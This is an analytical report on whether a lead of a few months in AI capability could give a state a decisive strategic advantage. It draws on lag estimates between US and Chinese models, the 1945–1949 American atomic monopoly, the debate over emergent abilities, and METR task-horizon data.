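# Capability thresholds at which a small AI deficit could become strategically decisive

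## What a capability threshold is, and when a small deficit would matter

In the debate on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security, a capability threshold is a level of ability below which a class of outcomes is practically out of reach and above which it is attainable. The idea has drawn attention because companies in the United States make the most capable AI models and their nearest followers, in China, are only months behind. A lead that short would give only a small edge if advantage grew steadily with ability, but if some abilities work like thresholds, it might give the leader something that the follower cannot get at all.

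If a state's AI systems are six months behind a rival's, in most uses it still gets the same work done, but a little later, or at greater cost and with more errors. The gap would matter strategically if it let the rival do something the weaker state could not do at all, such as break into a guarded network or find a hidden missile launcher, and if that advantage lasted long enough to change relations between them.

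The largest outcome of this kind is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts his definition and explains it as the power to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. A state could use better AI to win a war or cripple an enemy's power grid and still fall far short of world domination, so evidence that AI could make such attacks succeed does not show that it could give a state a decisive strategic advantage.

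Some people expect the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents expect AI to take over AI research first, at which point, they claim, even a lead of months could grow until no rival could catch up. The leader would then use its AI to design and run new weapons, such as massed drone swarms, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation.

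### One decisive step, or a long distance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the premise in this reasoning that a single step in capability can be decisive. Suppose frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day, advances through levels CL-1, CL-2, CL-3 and so on. Advocates of racing, they write, seem to imagine that some level CL-N gives a decisive strategic advantage over anyone with weaker AI, including a rival one step below at CL-(N-1). But progress may be more continuous, with no single step giving a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might defeat a rival with today's systems but not one only slightly behind. A decisive advantage would then require a much larger lead, such as CL-30 against CL-15.

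The two pictures differ in what happens to a follower that keeps pace. If developers climb one level a month and the follower trails by six months, the follower is at CL-24 when the leader reaches CL-30, and the 15-level gap required by the second picture never opens. On the first picture, the same follower loses everything during the month in which the leader reaches CL-N. The argument shows that "stronger AI wins" does not imply "slightly stronger AI wins", but it is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how much a level is worth or how long one takes to climb.

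The two pictures involve two kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability, such as being able to design a working device of some kind, and a rival's progress does not affect whether a system has reached it. A relative threshold is a certain distance from the rival. Planning a battle against an opponent who also plans with AI involves a relative threshold, because every improvement on the other side raises the standard that the leader has to meet.

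CL-N combines the two, because it is a fixed level that is supposed to confer superiority over a rival. For a rival at CL-(N-1) to be helpless, the leader's AI must be able to do something new, and the rival's AI must be unable to block it, repair the damage or threaten something equally bad in return. The second condition is easy to overlook, because descriptions of a new capability usually leave out how a nearly equal defender would respond.

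An advantage that comes from crossing an absolute threshold first is temporary, because the follower crosses it some months later. An advantage that depends on the size of the gap can last as long as the gap does, but a small gap is by assumption too small to provide one. If a small deficit is decisive, it will therefore mostly be because the leader crossed an absolute threshold first and used the advantage before the follower caught up.

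### Transition width, lag and conversion time

Three quantities determine whether that time is long enough.

- **Transition width** is the number of months of progress at the frontier that take success at a task from rare to routine. A threshold is sharp if the width is short and graded if it is long.
- **Lag** is the number of months after the leader at which a follower reaches the same measured ability.
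- **Conversion time** is the time the leader needs to turn the new capability into a military, political or economic result.

The three-part test built on them is this report's own and comes from none of the authors discussed here.

In a hypothetical example, states A and B improve at the same steady pace, with B lagging by L months. Each state's success rate follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as its ability grows, taking W months to rise from 10% of attempts, defined here as rare, to 90%, defined as routine. B therefore reaches 10% L − W months after A reaches 90%. During that interval, A succeeds routinely and B rarely does. If W is greater than L, the interval does not exist. If A needs C months after reaching 90% to convert its lead into a decisive advantage, it finishes within the interval only when W + C is less than L.

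| Width (months) | Lag (months) | Conversion time (months) | B's success rate when A reaches 90% | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | below 0.01% | A finishes one month before B reaches even 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | below 0.01% | B reaches 90% six months before A finishes |
| 18 | 6 | 3 | 68% | A never has the capability to itself |
| 18 | 24 | 3 | 2.5% | A finishes three months before B reaches 10% |

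B has the same six-month deficit in the first three rows, but the deficit decides the outcome only in the first, where the width is short compared with the lag and A converts before B arrives. The last row, which corresponds to CL-30 against CL-15, shows that a long enough lead shuts the follower out for a while even when the threshold is graded.

The example is simpler than any real case. A may shorten its conversion time by preparing in advance. B may see what is coming and steal the model or harden the target. A's gain also has to last after B reaches the same capability, since a gain that B can reverse a few months later decides little. The right success rates to use also vary with the task. An intruder who can try a thousand times unnoticed may need only a 1% success rate, but 90% is far too low for an attack that must work the first time.

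### How far behind the followers are

Of the three quantities, analysts have measured lag most often. Their answers run from two months to 14, largely because they count differently.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

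The same scores can support a lag of four, six or eight months, depending on how it is measured. The four-month figure comes from a lenient rule. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The open model counts as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the test data. If it must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The eight-month figure comes from the gap in scores, which was 8 index points. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

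The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a gap at the top of that range. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model had looked level with models only about two months old. CAISI committed to its tests beforehand, and some of them are not public, which gives developers less opportunity to train for them. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97%, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

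CAISI's method can also be used to estimate transition width roughly, although CAISI does not do so. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On the published scale, a gain of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so the American model's odds are about 12.5 times better. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 42% of the time. Going from 10% to 90% success multiplies the odds by 81, so the transition is 800 points wide. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the American frontier gained about 460 points in eight and a half months, and at that rate it would take about 15 months to gain 800.

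On the average test task, then, the width is nearly twice the lag, and an eight-month deficit about halves the follower's successes. The calculation cannot rule out sharp thresholds elsewhere, because the formula assumes that success rises equally steeply on every task, and averaging would hide a task where it rises unusually steeply.

Estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's finding of a widening gap with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which showed a roughly constant gap, and added that CAISI, a government centre, probably has a political agenda. In June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese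 models had largely erased it.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 did not settle the matter. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily on 9 October 2026, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the gap at four months.

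Late in October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that private questions or hidden answers carry 60% of the weight. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one rose from 3 points to 12, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The 12-point figure understates the gap because it counts as open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer had not yet released the weights. The best downloadable model scored 32, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The deficit also varied widely by test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on one hard knowledge test where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, but it beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test.

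*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, had also found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because outside companies often host the Chinese models during those tests and may run them badly. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months gives eight, which is CAISI's figure. Epoch AI itself says its number may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests and leading companies tend to keep some of their best models unreleased.

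A reasonable working range for the lag in general ability is six to nine months, with four months as a plausible lower bound. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a figure inside that range for cyber tasks alone. The newest estimate is a forecast at the upper end of the range. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote on 27 November that Chinese models may come to trail by up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying. With an eight-month lag, the deficit decides an outcome only if width and conversion time total less than eight months.

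### Export controls and the size of the lead

The value of a few months' lead is a practical question mainly because the United States restricts the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Developers need these chips both to train models and to run them for users, so a shortage limits how capable a country's AI is and how many copies it can run. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. *2028* also reports that Chinese developers remain close behind. They smuggle chips, rent data centres abroad, and practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The controls therefore delay Chinese developers but do not stop them. That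 delay gives the United States a moderate edge if the military uses of AI are graded, but it could matter far more if one of those uses has a sharp threshold and a short conversion time.

Anthropic wants the United States to have a longer lead over China in AI than the present one, which it puts at "at least several months". In a paper published on 14 May 2026, it argues that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company has a commercial interest in this, since Chinese developers compete with it for customers. It expects the contest to continue despite such a lead, with the leader using its time to set rules and strengthen its defences. It warns that calling the competition a "race" can give the false impression of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

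The paper is less consistent about small leads. In its unfavourable scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months, but the Chinese state adopts them faster and democracies get no security advantage from having developed the technology first. A lead of a few months therefore gives little advantage. Elsewhere the paper asserts, without evidence, that a government can field a new capability in targeting, swarm coordination or the discovery of software flaws within weeks, in which case even a brief lead could matter. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead is easier to defend. With an average width of about 15 months, a 24-month lead leaves the leader about nine months to convert, while a 12-month lead leaves none.

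Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would bring dominance and that a large one is easy to get. Drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, they think states may be unable to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons, such as drones, which factories take time to build. Catching up may also be easier than advancing the frontier, since a follower can distil or steal the leader's models. Observers generally place AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop a determined and well-resourced state. A rival that feared subjugation could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

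The two authors do not call any of this conclusive. Security may improve, and AI that speeds up AI research could quickly open a wide gap, although they think such speed would also make it more likely that nobody stays in control of the result. Their points about factories concern conversion time, and their points about theft and distillation concern lag. They offer a plausible alternative on transition width, which determines whether anything like CL-N exists, but no measurements.

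## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For those 49 months, the United States had a weapon that its rival could not yet build. That lag was more than five times as long as the six to nine months by which Chinese AI models now trail American ones.

### Why the threshold was sharp

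An atomic bomb works by fission: a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing more neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small piece of uranium or plutonium, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. Above a certain quantity, the critical mass, each round of fissions sets off a larger one, and an explosion becomes possible. The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated a critical mass of 10 kilograms shortly before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). British physicists reached a similar figure that July.

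Producing those kilograms took years, and a programme with nine-tenths of the material for one bomb had no weapon. Soviet engineers had to shut down their first plutonium-producing reactor for a year, and their enrichment plants delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Until they had enough plutonium for a bomb, their vast effort gave Stalin nothing he could use in a war. All three devices that the United States tried to detonate in the summer of 1945 worked. If transition width is the time the success rate took to rise from 0% to 100%, it was close to zero.

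There was a sharp threshold for producing a nuclear explosion. Defeating the Soviet Union, however, required many bombs, aircraft to carry them and crews able to hit their targets, so the chance of success rose gradually as the United States acquired more of each.

### A small arsenal

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released official stockpile figures for 1946 to 1961 in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The declassified table from the Department of Energy (1993) gives these numbers for the monopoly years:

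| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |

Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard statistical reference work, gives higher totals than the official series, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949. The official series is probably more reliable, but both show only a few bombs at first and most of the growth in the last two years.

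Production was slow partly because technical problems threatened to close part of the Hanford reactor, which made the plutonium. President Harry Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, and one witness remembered that he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The estimate at the time put the number of bombs needed to defeat the Soviet Union at about 400. In both series, the stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

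The bombs were also slow to prepare and hard to deliver. The political scientist Paul Avey writes in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* that in 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. All the assembly teams together could ready two a day, so preparing that year's 50 bombs would have taken almost a month. He adds that until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, all in one group based in New Mexico, and that they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. Battle gives a lower figure of 22 aircraft for 1947, and notes that Strategic Air Command, which would have flown the mission, had no access to the weapons because Truman kept them out of military hands in peacetime.

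Late in 1948 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target, and half the simulated bombs in 303 runs fell more than 10,100 feet away, too far for a Hiroshima-type weapon to destroy the target. The force was growing quickly by then. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, counts more than 120 atomic-capable aircraft and six assembly teams by January 1949.

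### What the war plans expected

American planners assumed that a war with the Soviet Union would begin with a Western retreat. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, while Britain estimated in March 1949 that Western forces could muster about ten against an attack. According to a policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948, the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe in about six months. The United States planned to respond with an atomic air campaign, then mobilise an army to retake Europe or threaten Russia.

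In May 1949 a committee of senior officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on what the first stage of the planned atomic campaign against the Soviet Union would achieve. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), examined a war plan called TROJAN, under which bombers would attack 70 target areas in about 30 days. By the official count, the 1948 stockpile held fewer than 70 bombs. The committee assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, because a separate study covered the chances of delivery.

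Even so, it expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40%, and only temporarily. Up to 2.7 million people would die, roughly one in ten of those living in the target cities. The Soviet government would not capitulate, and most of its people would become more willing to fight. The army's initial advance into Western Europe would continue largely unhindered, though shortages of fuel and equipment would weaken it later. Harmon and colleagues still called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and urged preparations for its early use.

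The emergency war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949 incorporated the finding. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the plan anticipated a third world war decided by ground campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. He adds that in the first five years after World War II, neither side's military planners thought the bomb could win a world war by itself.

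### The Berlin blockade

A weapon that cannot win a war may still frighten an opponent into concessions. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, thought he could use the bomb to put political pressure on the Soviet Union. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the Soviet side would be more willing to compromise, but it took a harder line. According to Holloway, Stalin believed that any sign of weakness would invite further pressure.

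The most direct test of the American monopoly came in 1948. The United States, Britain and France were preparing to create a West German state from their occupation zones, which Stalin saw as a serious threat to Soviet security. On 24 June the Soviet Union cut the last land and water routes from those zones to Berlin, a city deep inside the Soviet zone. It hoped to force the Western powers to negotiate over Germany or leave the city. The American monopoly did not deter Stalin from mounting this challenge before he had his own bomb.

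The United States announced on 15 July that it would send 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. Holloway calls their dispatch the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in these years. But the aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic weapons, and Avey thinks Soviet leaders probably knew this. An airlift saved the Western position. According to the History of Government blog's *Coal, Calories and Candy Bombers* (2018), the Western powers improvised it and for a long time nobody could be sure it would succeed, but it supplied a city of about 2.5 million people. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of West Germany.

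Avey nevertheless argues that the monopoly restrained Stalin. Soviet forces made no preparations for a wider war. They kept helping Western officials manage the air routes into Berlin, did not jam the airlift's radar, and let food and coal reach the western sectors from the Soviet zone. Cox thinks the Soviets had less choice, because they could not have stopped the airlift short of an act of war. But Avey cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who argues that jamming alone would have badly weakened it. If Trachtenberg is right, Stalin held back even from non-violent measures that might have won him the city.

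There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, a senior diplomat, recalled the General Staff's alarm at what even 10 to 15 American bombs could do to Soviet cities. After the Soviet test in 1949, Stalin remarked that if it had come a year or eighteen months later, the bomb might have been "tested" on the Soviet Union. He had also backed down during the monopoly, dropping his demand for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrawing his troops from Iran, and not pressing Turkey further after it refused him control of its straits.

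But Avey acknowledges that little direct evidence shows the bomb shaped particular Soviet decisions over Berlin. Stalin had other reasons for caution, including the enormous American capacity to mobilise for war, and economic considerations helped keep trade with the western sectors open.

In September 1949 the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to attack the South, but in January 1950 Stalin agreed to help it do so. This change soon after the monopoly ended may not strengthen Avey's case, because Holloway attributes it more to the communist victory in China than to the Soviet bomb. The Soviet arsenal was still tiny, with enough plutonium for a second bomb only on 1 November 1949 and for a third on 28 December.

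Holloway judges that the bomb made the Soviet Union both more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. It also gave the Americans the confidence to commit to defending Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The monopoly therefore probably gave the United States some protection against escalation and some help in holding its alliance together, but it did not make Stalin accept American terms.

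### Arguments for striking first

If the advantage was going to expire, the United States had a reason to use it while it lasted. According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before it can become a threat, spread among American strategists after 1945 and influenced their planning. Its supporters often expressed it cryptically because it went against a strong American ideal of never striking first.

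TIME's *Background For War* (1950), published after the monopoly had ended, set out the case that American superiority in atomic weapons would never again be so great. On this argument, the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres of American industry, and a larger American stockpile would then be little help. The article repeated the magazine's observation from August 1945 that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. The threshold in this argument is an absolute number of bombs, regardless of how many more the leader has.

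The military case for acting earlier was weak. Before 1949 the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have seized Western Europe in response. *NSC 68*, a 1950 National Security Council strategy paper, judged that American atomic forces could deliver a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war, but were not enough by themselves to improve the American position in the Cold War.

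Washington also had less time than it expected, since the Soviet test came several years earlier than the Central Intelligence Agency had thought probable. Truman was reluctant to use atomic weapons in any case. In September 1948 he approved a policy of readiness to use them in a war, but told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to make that decision.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

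Soviet spies shortened the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory where the Americans designed their bomb, passed on detailed information about the plutonium design, which Soviet designers largely copied. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, supplied material that confirmed Fuchs's. Historians are still identifying more spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported on Oscar Seborer, an engineer whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years.

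OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US government history, concludes that espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that it saved about two years. Holloway thinks the strong Soviet physics community could have built a bomb without stolen information, though more slowly.

Intelligence about the bomb had little effect in Moscow until the Americans used the weapon and showed that it worked. The Soviets obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in October 1941, while German armies were advancing on Moscow, and did nothing with it. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Even in 1945, with the first American test approaching, Soviet leaders felt no urgency, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). In May, Beria and the project's scientific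 head, Igor Kurchatov, asked for only about 400 more staff for the main laboratory. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, which by 1951 involved more than 600,000 people.

The Soviet Union could not get uranium through espionage, and in August 1945 it did not know where it would find enough. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, tried to keep the world's supplies in Western hands and claimed that December to control about 90% of them, as Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in their own zone of Germany. The attempt to deny them uranium resembles today's controls on AI chips, except that a country cannot overcome a chip shortage by discovering a natural deposit.

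The estimates above imply that, without spies, the monopoly might have lasted until some time between August 1950 and August 1951. The American stockpile passed 400 bombs around the end of that period, so even a six-year lead might have run out just as the United States acquired the arsenal its planners thought it needed. Using that arsenal would still have required a president willing to start a war that, by the committee's 1949 estimate, bombing alone would not end. The threshold was very sharp and the lag was four years, but the conversion time was longer than the lag because production was slow and there was little will to use the bomb.

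## Test scores that jump while ability rises steadily

Physicists could estimate how much fissile material a bomb needed before anyone had produced it, but nobody can calculate how capable an AI model must be to do a given task. The evidence for thresholds in AI therefore comes mostly from test scores. Some scores have jumped from near zero to high within a generation or two of models, and since 2022 researchers have argued over whether the models' abilities jumped too.

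### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected published results for language models of many sizes. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller models don't, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They plotted scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. In their examples, the score stays near the level of random guessing over a wide range of compute, then rises well above that level.

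In one test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, with 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA jumped only at about 10²³ operations, with 68 billion parameters. The threshold therefore depended on the model as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower it.

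Another test, Word in Context, requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with no major change in design and about eight times the compute. A developer limited to GPT-3's scale would have seen no improvement over guessing on this task.

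In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If it gets each token right with probability p, the chance that an answer of L tokens is fully correct is about p^L. For a five-token answer, that chance is 3% when p is 0.5, 33% when p is 0.8 and 77% when p is 0.95. As the model improves steadily at single tokens, its score on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers stays near zero at first and then rises steeply. The three researchers concede that the formula wrongly assumes errors on different tokens are independent, but its curves closely resemble the published ones.

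"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether such jumps come from the scoring method, using four sizes of GPT-3 and two arithmetic tasks. When only fully correct answers counted, scores on the longer sums jumped as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. The paper also used many more questions, because a test of 100 questions cannot distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

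Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the original examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only when the model rates the right multiple-choice option as the most probable. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under a rule that accounts for how much probability the model gave the right option. The researchers also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

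Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that exact-match scoring might disguise small, compounding gains as emergence, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because it did not show why the scores rose when they did or let them predict the scale at which the rise would happen.

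Later work has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. The 2025 paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes the main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, by Du and others, who compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On certain tasks, performance began to improve only when the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained under smooth scoring rules. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites separate evidence that when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results on some tasks fall into two clusters, as if each run either acquired the ability or did not.

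Sudden jumps in test scores seem to be uncommon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that general capabilities tend not to make large, sudden jumps. Dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare, and scores on most tasks with reported emergence rose by no more than 50 percentage points. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use the word for a sudden jump in accuracy and others for any ability that developers did not train for. Only the first meaning is relevant to capability thresholds.

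Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every jump, sharp thresholds may still exist where they matter strategically. Partial credit is a good way to track what a model is learning, but an attacker who gets through most of a network's defences and fails at the last one may gain nothing, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure for such a task. If they are right, though, surprises are less likely, because an observer who measures the underlying steps can see the rise coming.

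### Many steps in a row

The formula for tokens also applies to the steps of a long task. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, has 32 steps. If an AI succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all 32 with probability p³².

| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps in one attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
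| 80% | 0.08% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 50% |
| 95% | 19% | 99% |
| 98% | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.9% |

Raising the success rate at each step of an attack from 90% to 98% turns an attack that almost always fails into one that works about half the time. This means cutting the error rate from 10% to 2%, a fivefold reduction that may take many months even though the gain in ability looks small.

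At the pace implied by CAISI's tests, the odds of success at each step grow about 12.5-fold in eight and a half months. The chance that the whole attack succeeds then rises from 10% to 90% in about ten and a half months, compared with 15 months for a single-step task. Adding more steps delays this rise but hardly shortens it. When the leader succeeds 90% of the time, a follower eight and a half months behind succeeds about 27% of the time, compared with 42% on the single-step task. On these assumptions, chaining steps sharpens the threshold, but not enough to shut out a follower that close.

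Real steps are not independent. An AI that notices its own mistakes can go back and correct them, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. But one step may be much harder than the rest. An AI that does 31 steps perfectly but always fails the 32nd has a success rate of zero, and learning that one step would raise it to 100%. A follower that lacked only that step could never complete the task, despite being almost as capable as the leader overall. The last task in AI research that AI cannot yet do could have a similar effect.

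### Repeated attempts

An AI that completes each step 90% of the time has only a 3.4% chance of succeeding in one attempt at the 32-step attack, but an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Repeated attempts therefore make the threshold less sharp for a follower that is only slightly too weak. If the leader completes each step 98% of the time, the follower is about one-fifteenth as likely to succeed when each side tries once, but half as likely to succeed at least once when each side tries 20 times.

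A weaker follower gains much less from retries. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, even 20 attempts give it less than a 2% chance of completing the task at least once. The leader can retry too, so it will have crossed the threshold earlier than with a single attempt. If each step improves at the pace assumed above, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts rises from 10% to 90% in about three months. Retries therefore lower the ability an attacker needs, but they do not make the transition more gradual, and a follower benefits only once it is close to the lowered threshold.

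Retries do not always help. A state that tries to destroy an enemy's nuclear missiles in a surprise attack gets only one attempt. A failed intrusion may alert the defenders, who can then repair the flaw the intruder used. And if the true chance of success is zero, it remains zero after any number of attempts.

That last case is common. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do without human help, runs each model six times on every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Twenty attempts would help mainly with the mixed group. Treating every task in this range as a coin toss would greatly overstate the value of trying again.

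### Transition width in METR's data

METR's results allow a second estimate of transition width. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts an AI model's chance of success from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which updated the tasks, estimated a shorter doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months.

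On the original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For a later model to complete the 4-hour-49-minute tasks 80% of the time, its 80% horizon would have to be almost 11 times as long as Claude Opus 4.5's, which takes about 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, success on these tasks would take about 14 months to rise from 50% to 80%.

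The same calculation gives a shorter width for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model from 2026. Its horizons were at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, a ratio of at least 5.2. That is about 2.4 doublings, or nine and a half months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file for six models on the newer tasks, and gives a doubling time of 129 days. The table's last column is calculated from those figures.

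| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Months from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 11 |

All six widths equal or exceed the usual lag of six to nine months, and they cover only the middle of the curve. If success follows the same curve throughout, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about three times as long, or roughly 28 to 45 months. On tasks that the leader completes 80% of the time, a follower eight months behind would succeed about 60% of the time. By this measure, the threshold is clearly gradual.

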